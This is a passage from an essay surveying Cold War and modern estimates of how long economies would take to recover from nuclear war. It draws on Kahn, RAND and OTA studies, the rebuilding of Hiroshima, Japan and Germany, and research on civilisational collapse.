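The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so about 20 million would survive in the last row. Kahn called these outcomes "tragic but distinguishable". He wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, while many people thought any nuclear war would be the end of everything. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960), published the same year, included long-term recuperation among the risks that leaders might weigh in deciding whether to go to war.

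### How Kahn reached his figures

The recovery times in the table rise almost in proportion to the deaths, at one year for every 1.6 to 2.5 million people killed. A detailed model would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the table is probably a set of rounded judgments. Kahn was fairly open about presenting judgments as numbers. In a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter 2010), he argued that only numbers could communicate even intuitive notions accurately, though they might give "an appearance of great certainty".

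Kahn based the table on a division of the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest urban areas and a "B country" of small cities, towns and farmland. He thought the B country could survive without the big cities and had enough industry and skill to rebuild them in about ten years. He also pointed to the Soviet Union, which by his account lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years.

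*Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a review for the US government's emergency agency, describes the calculations that the economist Paul Clark did for a 1958 RAND study directed by Kahn. Clark assumed that 1,500 Mt of explosions completely destroyed the 50 largest US metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of the country's manufacturing capacity. He then divided the economy into nine sectors and assumed that each would produce in proportion to the capacity it had left. He calculated that total output after one year would be 56% of its pre-war level.

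Clark's result after ten years depended on how much people consumed. When the economy invested at a constant rate and used its new capital to make consumer goods, output reached 89% of the pre-war level. When consumption stayed flat for the first five years, output reached 128%. If growth was steady after the first year, these results imply rates of about 5% and 10% a year, and output would pass its pre-war level after about 12 and 7 years respectively. The five-year difference comes entirely from how long survivors would accept austerity. Even 128% is less than the 134% the economy would have reached without a war, growing at 3% a year.

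Kahn listed the assumptions he considered optimistic. The political environment would be favourable, people would patch up the damage and keep the economy moving, and somebody would deal with the bottlenecks. "Bourgeois" virtues such as hard work and thrift would survive, and people would accept lower standards of safety and comfort. He also assumed that any effects the study had neglected would be unimportant. The table does not show what happens if one of these assumptions fails.

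Economists disagreed about whether history supported him. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, another RAND paper, expected a period of privation but thought the historical record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. *Social Effects of Nuclear War*, an early article in the journal *Nuclear Information*, considered the recoveries of Germany and the Soviet Union after 1945 but found no reasonable parallel between the disorder of those years and the effects of a thermonuclear war.

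### From surviving factories to a recovery date

Later studies replaced Clark's nine sectors with as many as 178 but mostly kept his method. An analyst assumed an attack, estimated how much capital and labour each industry would have left, and used an input-output table to find out what the remaining industries could produce together. Such a table records how much of each industry's output every other industry uses. For industry i, it gives

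X_i = a_i1·X_1 + a_i2·X_2 + … + F_i

Here X_i is the total output of industry i, and a_i1 is the amount of industry i's product that industry 1 needs to make one unit of its own. F_i is what remains for consumers, government, investment and export. A computer could then search for the largest total output that kept every industry within its surviving capacity. To get a recovery date, the analyst also had to make an assumption about investment or growth.

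Suppose an attack cuts output to 40% of its old level, after which it grows by 8% a year. Output is back to normal when 0.4 × 1.08^t = 1, so

t = ln(2.5) / ln(1.08) ≈ 12 years

At 4% annual growth, the economy takes 23 years to return to its prewar level. If it would have grown by 3% a year without the war, it takes 19 years to catch up with that path, even at 8% annual growth.

Now suppose that every 100 units of output require 5 units of refined oil. The surviving factories could produce 40 units with 2 units of oil, but the surviving refineries can supply only 1, so output is 20. If refining also grows by 8% a year, recovery takes 21 years instead of 12. If no refineries survive and there is no other source of refined oil, output is zero and stays there at any growth rate.

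An optimistic view is that people would repair the refineries first. If that took three years and everything else stayed in working order, recovery would be delayed by only about three years. In 1969, Bernard Sobin found an extreme case of a cheap repair. In his model, the economy that survived a large attack on American cities could support 151 million people, and investing $295 million in just four food-processing industries raised this to 200 million. The sum is tiny for an economy of that size, but the calculation assumes that somebody can identify the right factories, find the builders and pay them.

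### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Oil refining was a weak point in several studies Hill reviewed. In 1969 Stephen Allen of the Stanford Research Institute simulated attacks on single industries. In the refinery attack, fifty 3-Mt weapons destroyed 45% of refining capacity, but 96% of the population and 89% of manufacturing survived. Even so, this attack reduced national output more than similar attacks on the chemical, machinery and metals industries. Allen explained that the refining industry had never had much spare capacity, so almost any damage to it would hold back the whole economy.

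A bottleneck's severity depends on whether producers can manage without the missing input. In 1965 J. Wright and B. Smith simulated attacks of 6,920 and 10,600 Mt, which left 82% and 68% of industrial capacity standing. When they required every factory to use the same inputs as before the war, the usable capacity was zero in both cases. When they removed the inputs they thought factories could do without, most of the surviving capacity became usable. The actual usable capacity must lie between these results, but the calculation could not show where, because Wright and Smith had chosen which inputs to remove.

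The result also depended on what the economy was supposed to produce. Henry Peskin of the Institute for Defense Analyses ran one attack through his model in the same year with three different goals. Output per survivor was $754 a year when the economy could produce any mix of goods, $348 when it had to keep the pre-war mix, and $123 when it had to give priority to people's minimum needs. Adding extra shifts roughly doubled output in each case, so much of the projected recovery depended on people's willingness to work longer hours.

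There were good reasons to expect people to find substitutes. One study included a design for a makeshift unit that could produce diesel from crude oil much sooner than a rebuilt refinery. But input-output tables could hide shortages. In 1977 a team studying the aluminium industry found that a table with 367 sectors left out some necessary supplies, such as the heat-resistant brick that lines furnaces. Other inputs looked unimportant because they cost little, although nothing could replace them.

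Total output could be a poor guide to survival. In a 1978 study, the US Federal Preparedness Agency compared two attacks, each using 1,200 weapons with a total yield of 6,000 Mt. In the first, two-thirds of the weapons hit military targets, and the agency thought the economy could meet the needs of survival unless severe epidemics broke out. In the second, two-thirds hit civilian targets. Total supply in the first full year of recovery was still almost five times the final demand the agency considered essential, but 16 industries fell short, including the makers of drugs, turbines, electrical transformers, telephone equipment and locomotives. The agency concluded that the country would most likely not survive as a nation.

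Most earlier studies were more optimistic. In 1973 Francis Dresch and Sanford Baum estimated that the economy would take "up to a decade" to regain its pre-war output after a heavy attack. In their model, investment went where it would most increase future output, while policy set the level of consumption. They advised caution about the result until someone had checked it with a more detailed model.

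### Winter's race against empty stores

A growth rate of 8% requires investment, and an economy can invest only what its people do not have to consume. *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963) builds its analysis on this point. It examines how surviving resources and technology would limit production, and under what conditions an economy could keep going without outside help, but it makes no forecast and gives no recovery date.

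Winter called an economy viable if it could do three things at once. It had to give workers and their families enough to stay productive and willing to work, meet fixed claims such as defence and care for the disabled, and replace equipment and stocks as they wore out or ran down. In Hill's version of the model, an economy with no stored food breaks even when

L·f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

L is the number of workers, K the amount of capital, and f(K/L) the output per worker, which rises with capital per worker. On the right, c is the amount each worker has to consume, d the share of capital that wears out each year, and R the fixed claims. The equation gives a critical amount of capital, K*. Below K*, the economy can recover only if people live on stored goods while they rebuild. Winter described this recovery as a race between rebuilding capital and running out of stocks.

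Suppose, as a simplified example, that each year a unit of capital produces half a unit of output and a tenth of all capital wears out. Workers and the government need 50 units of output a year. The critical amount of capital is then 50/(0.5 − 0.1), or 125 units. If the war leaves 100 units, they produce 50 units of output in the first year. Meeting the needs of workers and the government would use all of it, leaving nothing for repairs.

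With 40 units of food and other necessities in store, people can live mainly on those and put 40 units of new output into rebuilding. Ten of those units replace worn-out capital, so capital rises to 130, and the economy can then grow without its stores. If only 30 units are in store, capital reaches 120 and then shrinks. The decline is slow at first, to 118 and then 115, but by the seventh year the economy no longer produces the 50 units that people need. In this example, less than three months' supplies separate recovery from collapse, and the failing economy looks healthy enough for several years.

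Winter thought that even his model would probably give results that were too optimistic, because it treats all capital as interchangeable. A real country might have plenty of textile mills but too few refineries, or have its workers in one region and its machines in another.

### Who would organise the work

In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment described the aftermath of an all-out Soviet attack as the same kind of race. It expected few desperate shortages at first, except of medicines, because fewer people would share the surviving stocks. It thought enough equipment would probably survive and that people could scavenge raw materials from the ruins, but it had its most serious doubts about organisation.

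People would not leave home to work if they expected looters to empty the house, and they would need some form of payment. Barter is inefficient, and paying people in ration cards takes a stronger government than the country would probably have. The government would want to know what had survived, but owners would hide their stocks for fear of confiscation. Workers might refuse to move near a usable factory if there was no housing for their families. Nobody would want to repair a building whose ownership was in dispute. The country might even split into regions that fought each other.

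If production failed to catch up before stocks ran out, consumption would have to fall to the level of new output. This would probably reduce production further, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the resulting spiral might leave the United States with "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". It expected the economy to recover after an attack on military targets alone. Kahn's table implies that a bigger war would only delay recovery, whereas in the 1979 account a big enough war makes it uncertain whether the economy would recover at all.

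Planners had neglected organisation from the start. Hill quotes a complaint from 1955 that only one of the 263 recommendations of Project East River, a large civil defence study, dealt with legal and economic organisation. In 1964 Dresch designed a national schedule for investment and materials, with 509 regional institutions to supply the information. He abandoned it four years later because it would be too unwieldy for quick decisions. Hill thought the government could not run a damaged economy centrally and would do better to issue a new currency and let prices guide production. His criticism of central planning is reasonable, but markets also need security and trust, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought might be missing.

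Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, were more optimistic about how survivors would behave. After consulting more than forty scientists and officials, they expected most survivors to cooperate if they had the basic necessities and a recovery plan that made sense. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but also no way to prove that the country could recover. They gave up trying to define recovery because every definition had absurd consequences. If recovery meant regaining pre-war output per person, for example, ten survivors living at the pre-war standard would count as a recovered nation.

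Around the same time, modellers began to include management and morale. In a 1979 simulation by Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner, an economy with adequate productive capacity could either become viable or collapse, depending on how people managed it. A year later, David Peterson and colleagues found that growth in their simulation soon returned to its old rate after a loss of 10% of all resources. After a loss of 50%, the economy stagnated at a third of what its surviving resources could have produced, because people lost confidence and worked less. When the modellers held confidence at its normal level, growth resumed even after the 50% loss.

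Peterson and colleagues put the threshold for this downward spiral somewhere between 25% and 50% destruction. They based the psychological part of the model on qualitative evidence from past disasters, so the threshold is little more than an informed guess. But the earlier models also relied on a guess, since leaving morale out meant assuming that people who had lost their families and cities would work as they had before.

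### The 80% who survived by assumption

Estimates of economic recovery depend on the number of survivors, who supply the labour and consume the stocks. One widely quoted number came from CRP-2B, a computer simulation that American civil defence planners produced in 1976. It simulated an attack on the United States with 1,444 weapons totalling 6,559 Mt. One projection for this attack was 85 to 125 million deaths in a population of about 218 million, which would mean a survival rate of 43% to 61%. In the 1980s, however, officials and members of Congress quoted a rate of 80%.

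The 80% was an input to the simulation. The planners assumed that three to five days of rising tension would give people time to evacuate the cities, and that 80% of the population of the target areas would leave and survive. Charles Estes, a Defense Department official, later confirmed that this was "an entering assumption". The assumption came from a survey of civil defence managers, academics and contractors. As people repeated the number, they began to call the simulation a study and the 80% its finding.

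The simulation therefore provided no evidence that evacuation would work. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford radiologist and anti-nuclear activist, calculated that the same attack would leave one hospital bed for every 563 severely injured people. Accounting for the collapse of medical care, he estimated that only about 60 million Americans would survive.

Even a successful evacuation could make economic recovery harder at first. It would save people but leave their factories and warehouses behind, so more survivors would have to live on the same stocks. In Winter's terms, each extra worker raises the amount the economy has to produce, but may add little to output if there are too few machines. A high survival rate therefore does not by itself imply a quick recovery.

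Some officials thought that preparation could protect industry as well. *Industrial Preparedness and Nuclear War Survival* (1976), the record of a hearing by the Joint Committee on Defense Production, includes testimony from T. K. Jones of the aircraft maker Boeing and a Boeing report on how industry could survive and recover. Jones later joined the Defense Department and told the journalist Robert Scheer that the United States could recover from an all-out war in two to four years. Clark's most favourable result was a longer recovery from a much smaller war.

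Arthur Katz, who had written a study of the economic and social consequences of nuclear attack for the same committee, became one of the main critics of such claims. In 1982 he and Sima Osdoby argued in a paper for the Cato Institute that the damage to society had been "greatly understated". They objected to measuring a war by its warheads, megatons and casualties, because a technical society depends on economic, political and social arrangements that such counts leave out. They applied this argument to attacks on military targets as well as on cities, and questioned whether mass evacuation was workable.

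Katz and Osdoby also concluded that if an industrial society is so easy to cripple, a country needs fewer warheads to deter an attack than its planners think. The critics therefore had a policy to defend, as did the civil defence researchers who wanted money for shelters and planning. On method, the critics had the better case. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that the surviving nation would be far weaker than one would expect from counting its remaining assets and skills, and several government modellers had found the same.

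### What kept the estimates short

The estimates that recovery would take about a decade depended on fast growth, which required people to accept low consumption for years and someone to direct the savings to the right industries. West Germany and Japan showed after 1945 that this is possible, but both had help from an undamaged United States. The assumption of effective organisation probably shortened the estimates more than any other optimistic assumption. Slower growth would delay recovery by years or decades, but without organisation the surviving factories might not start up at all.

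The other main assumption behind these estimates was an undamaged countryside with normal weather. In 1966 Norman Hanunian of RAND simulated eight attacks and found that farming generally survived better than the rest of the economy. Farm workers' survival rates were often about 50% higher than those of city workers. This was good evidence for Kahn's argument about the B country as long as the damage came only from blast, fire and fallout, but smoke would also reach farms that the bombs had missed.

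None of the early estimates included smoke or prolonged cooling. Greene and his co-authors considered dust but expected most of it to fall fairly quickly, so that any change in climate would be temporary. The Office of Technology Assessment's account of the economic race assumed no significant ecological damage. Even in 1987, four years after the first studies of nuclear winter, Hill excluded weather from his review as beyond its scope.

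Cold years would make the race Winter described much harder to win. In the example with 100 units of surviving capital, the economy needs at least 35 units in store, enough for about eight months, to reach the critical level. If cold and poor harvests cut output by a fifth for the first three years, it needs about 66 units, enough for nearly 16 months. A fifth is a mild assumption for a large war, since simulated harvests after the 150 Tg war fall much further. With losses that large, the economy could not reach the critical level unless people found another source of food.

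## How bombed cities and defeated countries rebuilt

Some historical evidence supported the planners who expected an economy to recover within a decade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew back after nuclear attacks, as did many German and other Japanese cities after conventional bombing. These cities are still the best evidence for a fast recovery.

### The first months in Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 destroyed about two-thirds of the city's buildings. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*, a chapter of a US Strategic Bombing Survey report, estimates that 70,000 to 80,000 people died. The city government later estimated that about 140,000 had died by the end of the year. Yet most of the districts still standing had electricity the next day, trains ran through the city after two days, and some telephones worked after nine days. Ito (2015), in *Reconstruction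 of Hiroshima Industry 1945-1960*, reports that trams returned to a 1.5 km stretch near the centre on 9 August, although only three of the city's 123 trams were in full working order.

These dates make the recovery look quicker than it was. So many people had died or fled that demand for most services had fallen even further than supply, and engineers had to restore only minimal service. The city centre had no water pressure because blast and fire had broken 70,000 pipe connections in buildings. Nobody tried to run the sewage pumping stations, even the eight with only slight damage.

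Most of the effective help came from outside the ruins. An army commander took charge on 7 August, turned army buildings on the edge of the city into shelters and hospitals, and handed out army food and clothing. The explosion had killed or injured more than 90% of the city's doctors and left only three of its 45 civilian hospitals usable, so medical teams had to come from elsewhere and arrived late.

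Nagasaki's repair service stopped working. Only three members of the city's public works crew turned up, so the prefecture, the next level of government, had to take over the repair of roads, bridges and water mains. Shipyard workers and police cleared the main road with rakes and shovels. Trams were still not running in mid-November. By then about 143,000 people were living in Nagasaki. Hiroshima had about 137,000, down from about 245,000 on the day of the attack.

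Most of Hiroshima's industry survived because the big factories stood on the outskirts. The American investigators calculated that plants responsible for nearly three-quarters of the city's output could have resumed normal work within 30 days if the war had continued. In Nagasaki, three of the four Mitsubishi companies that dominated the city's industry suffered serious damage, and the investigators thought the arms plants would need 15 months to get back to two-thirds of their capacity. These were estimates of what the machines could do, but according to Ito, Hiroshima's surviving factories stood idle immediately after the war, partly because Japan was so short of energy and raw materials.

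### Why people went back to the centre

Hiroshima Prefecture had 100,000 manufacturing workers in 1940, 90,000 in 1946 and 114,000 in 1948. These figures don't show that the city's manufacturing fully recovered in three years, because they cover the whole prefecture and leave out workshops with fewer than five workers. The number of those workshops fell by 72% between 1940 and 1948, probably because so many had been in the city centre.

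Hiroshima had lost its sources of revenue, and the national government was almost bankrupt. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) digitised records for individual city blocks and found that the centre was again the main hub of business and housing within five years of the bombing. According to the City of Hiroshima's *Hiroshima Peace Memorial City Construction Law*, a special law passed in August 1949 made rebuilding a national project and brought in more subsidies. The law came too late to explain the centre's recovery.

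They argue that people returned largely because they expected others to. A shop needs customers nearby, and residents want to live near shops and jobs, so a crowded district attracts more people. If everyone expects the centre to fill up again, it makes sense for each person to go back. But their model also has a second solution, in which nobody expects the centre to recover and it stays empty. They suggest that government plans, surviving property rights, tram lines and popular stories about rebuilding helped people to expect a recovery. The second solution comes from a model fitted mainly to data from 1955 to 1975, so it doesn't show that Hiroshima came close to abandonment. It does mean that a bombed city may need people to expect its recovery, as well as a good site and willing workers.

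### Testing whether bombing left a mark

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether bombing permanently changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities. American bombers had attacked 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and leaving 40% of their people homeless. Other cities escaped because they were out of range or because the Americans were saving them as possible nuclear targets, which made the bombing something like an experiment.

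The two economists followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. Suppose the war changes a city's share of the national population by an amount ν, measured in logarithms, and a fraction ρ of this change remains at the end of the recovery period. Then

growth in share after the war = (ρ − 1)·ν + other influences

The coefficient on ν is zero if the damage is permanent (ρ = 1) and −1 if the city regains everything it lost (ρ = 0). Davis and Weinstein measured ν by growth between 1940 and 1947, but used only the part that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict, so that they would not mistake ordinary growth for bomb damage.

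For recovery up to 1960, the coefficient was −1.05. Adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate changed it to −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. By the adjusted estimates, a typical bombed city had regained about three-quarters of its lost share after 15 years and all of it after 20, though the margin of error for 1965 includes a recovery of only about 70%.

In most of these cities, the result mainly reflects refugees returning home, since deaths averaged only 1% of the population in cities that had any. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test because, in the study's data, the bombs immediately killed 20.8% and 8.5% of their residents. Davis and Weinstein's graph shows both cities returning to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than other cities. They don't give a recovery year for either city, but they find that cities generally recovered within about 20 years. Many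 families in the two cities never recovered, and newcomers and births must have replaced many of the dead.

The study measures each city's share of the country's population, which limits what it can show about a nuclear war. In a country with two cities of equal size, a war that kills half the people in one city reduces that city's share from a half to a third, and the method can be used to test for a rebound. But a war that kills half the people in both cities leaves their shares unchanged, so the method detects no damage.

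The same problem affects the study's finding about aid. Davis and Weinstein estimate that reconstruction spending added less than one percentage point to the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when the cities grew by 55% to 96%. But they counted only money directed to particular places. Food aid and industrial subsidies that went to the whole country could have been vital without making one city grow faster than another.

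### Germany and Vietnam

In *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2002) applied a similar test to Germany. They found that bombing had only a temporary effect on the growth of West German cities, but they found no return to the old pattern in East Germany. They thought the different economic systems were the most likely reason. This is plausible, but the Soviet Union also removed a lot of East German industrial equipment and millions of people left for the West, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of central planning.

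*The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó, 2012) found that even in West Germany, industry remained badly disrupted until cities rebuilt their housing. Without enough homes for workers, cities were short of labour and left industrial capacity unused, while the rural economy grew because it had gained workers.

In a 2011 study, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland compared heavily bombed districts of Vietnam with other districts. They found no robust lasting effect of American bombing on poverty, consumption or population density by 2002. Like the Japanese study, theirs compares places within a country, so it can't show how much poorer the war made Vietnam as a whole. Takeda and Yamagishi list the Vietnam study among several in which wartime destruction had only temporary effects. They note that other kinds of shock have often changed where people live for much longer, perhaps because fewer people expected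 a return to normal.

### How long the defeated economies took

National output is a better test than city shares, and it shows a weaker recovery in the first years. Ito reports that Japan's industrial output, indexed to 100 in 1935, was in the 30s in 1946 and 1947, in the 60s in 1949, 83 in 1950 and 111 in 1951. Output therefore did not pass its 1935 level until six years after Japan's surrender. If it had grown by a modest 3% a year from 1935, the index would have reached about 160 in 1951, so actual output was still almost a third below that path. Part of the rise from 1950 to 1951 was luck, because the Korean War began in June 1950 and brought a surge of orders.

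In mid-1948, three years after the war ended, West Germany's industrial output was still about half its 1936 level, but it passed that level by 1950. This baseline also dates from well before the war's end.

Depending on the quantity and the baseline, the Japanese record alone gives recovery times from one day to about 20 years:

| What recovered | Standard | Time after the war or attack |
|---|---|---|
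| Electricity in Hiroshima's surviving districts | Basic service | 1 day |
| Manufacturing jobs in Hiroshima Prefecture | 1940 level | 3 years |
| Hiroshima's centre | Again the city's main hub | Within 5 years |
| Japan's industrial output | 1935 level | 6 years |
| Bombed cities' share of the population | Pre-war growth trend | About 20 years |

### When money and property failed

Hirshleifer, who rejected pessimism about recovery from a nuclear war, surveyed modern disasters for RAND in *Disaster and Recovery* (1963). In some of his cases, the economy kept declining after the fighting stopped. He attributed such collapses to threats to property and the breakdown of money, neither of which causes visible destruction (passage reprinted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2021).

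Russia was his most extreme case. Between 1917 and 1921 the Bolsheviks seized farmers' surplus food, conscripted labour and tried to do without markets. By 1920 industrial output was 20% of its 1913 level and the harvest was 54% of its pre-war average, according to *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. In 1921 the government replaced the seizures with a tax in kind and made private trade legal again. By 1923 industrial output had risen by 75%, but was still only about 36% of its 1913 level. The Fraser Institute calls this rise a boom.

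In Germany, the Allies kept Hitler's price controls after the surrender, although the money supply had grown more than tenfold. Money bought little, so city dwellers rode out to the countryside to trade furniture and clothes for potatoes. The official ration in the American zone was 1,040 kilocalories a day in April 1947, hardly more than the 950 distributed in July 1945. In June 1948 a currency reform cut the money supply by 93%, and the economist Ludwig Erhard began to lift the controls. Goods reappeared in the shops the next day. Short-haul rail travel soon fell to less than 40% of its earlier volume, because people no longer had to travel to find food.

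Hirshleifer explained the mechanism in a later article for Econlib, an online economics library. When a government caps food prices to keep the cities calm, farmers deliver less food. People leave the cities to find it, and industrial production falls. If the government then takes crops by force, farmers may stop growing a surplus. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people between 1917 and 1920.

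The sequence fits Russia and Germany well, but price controls alone don't explain it. Britain controlled food prices throughout the war and still fed its cities, because it had a working administration and its money kept its value. After a nuclear war, a government might have neither, and there might be too little food to feed everyone whatever the prices.

### What a general nuclear war would take away

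Hirshleifer distinguished disasters that strike a community from those that strike a whole society. The raids on Hamburg in 1943 destroyed half the city's buildings, yet its central bank reopened on the seventh day and the city regained 80% of its productivity within months. The rest of Germany could absorb Hamburg's refugees and send supplies, but such support may fail when the whole society is in trouble. Hirshleifer had earlier warned in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* that the social and political effects of very heavy bombing might outweigh the material losses.

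Japan in 1945 was somewhere between the two. About 80% of the cities that Davis and Weinstein studied were virtually untouched, but these held only 37% of the urban population, so the damage was hardly local. Still, the countryside and most of the transport network functioned. A general nuclear war could destroy many of the places that would otherwise send doctors, food and building materials. Larger weapons would also damage more of a city's outskirts. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its explosive force, so a 100-kiloton bomb reaches about twice as far as the 12-kiloton one that Davis and Weinstein give for Hiroshima. A factory 5 km from a 100-kiloton explosion would face about the same blast pressure as buildings 2.5 km from the Hiroshima explosion. If the bomb were 1 megaton, the factory would face the pressure felt 1.1 km from the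 Hiroshima explosion, well inside the area where almost nothing was left standing.

Both countries also had governments above the level of the ruined cities. Nagasaki could turn to its prefecture for help, and the prefecture could turn to the national government. Later, the occupying powers kept order and reformed the currencies. If a war destroyed capitals and regional centres together, there might be no higher level of government left to take over.

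The attacks also stopped when Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, so people could return and build without expecting another raid. Both bombs had exploded high in the air, and the American investigators found too little radioactive material on the ground to cause casualties. Fallout from weapons that exploded at ground level could keep rescuers and builders away from places that the blast had spared.

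Food may be the most important difference. Germans went hungry for three years even though sunlight was normal and the United States sent food. After the 150 Tg war, if the world's food were shared equally, each person would get about half to two-thirds of the lowest German ration, and no undamaged superpower would be there to send more.

Optimists can reply that these are losses of physical things, while an economy depends mainly on what people know. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Stuart Mill marvelled at how quickly countries recovered after an enemy had devastated them, which he explained by the skills and land their inhabitants still had. Hiroshima partly supports this view. Shipyards that could not build ships made pots, ploughs and temple bells, and workers from closed military plants started businesses. Toyo Kogyo, now Mazda, went back from making arms to making three-wheeled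 trucks.

But Mill added the condition that the war must not have killed most of the working population or left them to starve. Japan easily met this condition, since the bombing killed about 300,000 people by the American count, less than half a per cent of the population. Cold War projections for a large attack on the United States put deaths at 39% to 57% of the population, before any famine. Some knowledge would certainly survive in books and in people, but the survivors might not include enough refinery engineers or plant breeders, or might be unable to find them.

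The optimists' better argument is that countries outside the war could help. After a US-Russian war, Australia, Argentina and Brazil might still have working governments and industries, but they would also be coping with cold years and would have far less to spare than the United States had in 1945. A war between India and Pakistan would leave nearly all the world's industry intact, so the experience of Japan and Germany is a reasonable guide to how fast survivors there could rebuild their cities, as long as food exporters kept selling.

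## Whether an industrial society could restart after collapse

Japan and Germany rebuilt after the Second World War with food, fuel and equipment from places that the war had not damaged. If a nuclear war caused a collapse, meaning the loss of industry, trade and central government over most of the world, few such places would be left. Estimates of the recovery time then rise from decades to centuries or millennia, and there is much less evidence for them.

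### How a limited war could spread

Most countries would probably escape attack in a nuclear war, so a worldwide collapse would require the damage to spread, for example through finance. An exporter ships grain or fuel only if a bank can vouch for the payment. Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025), in *Global Nuclear Effects*, point out that the financial centers of New York, London, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul are all in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection. In 1982, Katz and Osdoby thought that losing financial records would destroy proof of ownership and bring down the banks. Digital systems are now more spread out and have more backups, which reduces that danger.

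A 2025 study led by Łukasz Gajewski estimated that cascading financial losses from a nuclear war could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That is less than 1% of the world's annual output, so these losses alone would not cause a collapse. A breakdown in payments that stopped ships from sailing would be more dangerous.

Fuel and electricity production depend on each other. Refineries run on electricity, and many power stations need diesel to bring in coal and spare parts. Suppose that after a war refineries can make only 90% of the diesel that power stations need to maintain their output, and power stations can supply only 90% of the electricity that refineries need to maintain theirs. Each full round of these shortages cuts output to 81% of its previous level, and five rounds cut it to 35% of where it started. A government could stop this spiral early by giving refineries first claim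 on electricity, but only if it still had the authority and information to do so.

Farmers would feel the shortages by the next harvest. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and modern farms also depend on diesel, pesticides and pumped water. In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how yields of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would change if the world lost its industrial infrastructure. Yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks were gone. Europe and the Americas would lose much more than most of Africa, where farmers use fewer of these inputs.

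The estimate comes from comparing places that use many inputs with places that use few. Farmers who have always managed without fertiliser have manure, draught animals and suitable seed, so a mechanised farm that suddenly lost its supplies might do worse than theirs at first. The estimate also leaves out the cold. If the two losses simply multiplied, a 12% loss from cold and a 40% loss from missing inputs would leave 53% of the normal harvest. But a war between India and Pakistan would not by itself remove all the world's fertiliser and fuel, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

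Jehn and colleagues used their model of the grain trade to compare a loss of infrastructure with a loss of sunlight. When lost infrastructure reduced world harvests as much as 37 Tg of soot would, most countries lost 25% to 50% of their grain and soybean imports. That was about half the loss in the soot case, because the damage was more evenly spread. Cold can also damage infrastructure directly. A 2026 study led by Lamilla Cuellar found that frost would reach deeper into the ground after a nuclear war and probably disrupt drinking water supplies across large parts of the northern hemisphere.

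In a 2026 Nuclear Threat Initiative paper on cascading disasters, Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that such systems are built for efficiency instead of resilience, so even a limited nuclear exchange could become a global crisis. The mechanisms he describes are real, but they don't show that a crisis would end in collapse. In 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded more than 100,000 flights, and ten years later COVID-19 disrupted supply chains everywhere, but neither came close to ending industrial life. The National Academies committee points out that trade links can also bring help from places a disaster missed.

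Nobody yet knows how large a war would have to be to cause a collapse. The committee found that researchers lack the data and models to connect a particular war with a particular social outcome. Most economic models assume that supply and demand stay close to balance while people adjust gradually, so they are poorly suited to studying the sudden loss of ports, workers and power.

A 1987 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Nuclear Crash*, avoided that assumption. Its model of the US economy let a shortage in one industry persist and spread to others. In one scenario, 240 weapons hit the energy industry. According to Stoutland and colleagues, the loss of bottleneck industries such as oil refining would disrupt transport and energy so badly that most Americans would starve, and the survivors would live at a "near-medieval" level for decades. This is evidence that a few hundred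 weapons could cripple one large economy. A global collapse would also require economies that were not attacked to fail.

### Would enough people be left?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has written two of the most detailed studies of what would happen after a collapse. The first, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), considers catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. In the 50% case, which leaves buildings and the climate unharmed, most of the experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere. One told her that the economy might collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, but she could not find a written source for that threshold.

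If the systems did fail, she expects survivors to live on leftover goods for one to ten years. During this "grace period" they would have to learn to farm, fish or forage. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers, so a lot of the knowledge exists outside the industrial economy. But well-equipped European explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find or prepare the food.

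Her argument against extinction is that survivors would be scattered. If there are n separate groups and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, the probability that all of them die out is

P = qⁿ

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead form 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% risk, the chance is 45%, although groups that large would be much harder to wipe out.

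The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance of a single disaster that killed every group, such as a new disease or a much longer winter, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated failures would make her calculation too optimistic. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. Even in the Rutgers team's famine estimate for the 150 Tg war, more than a billion people survive.

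### How Rodriguez gets from 10,000 years to 100

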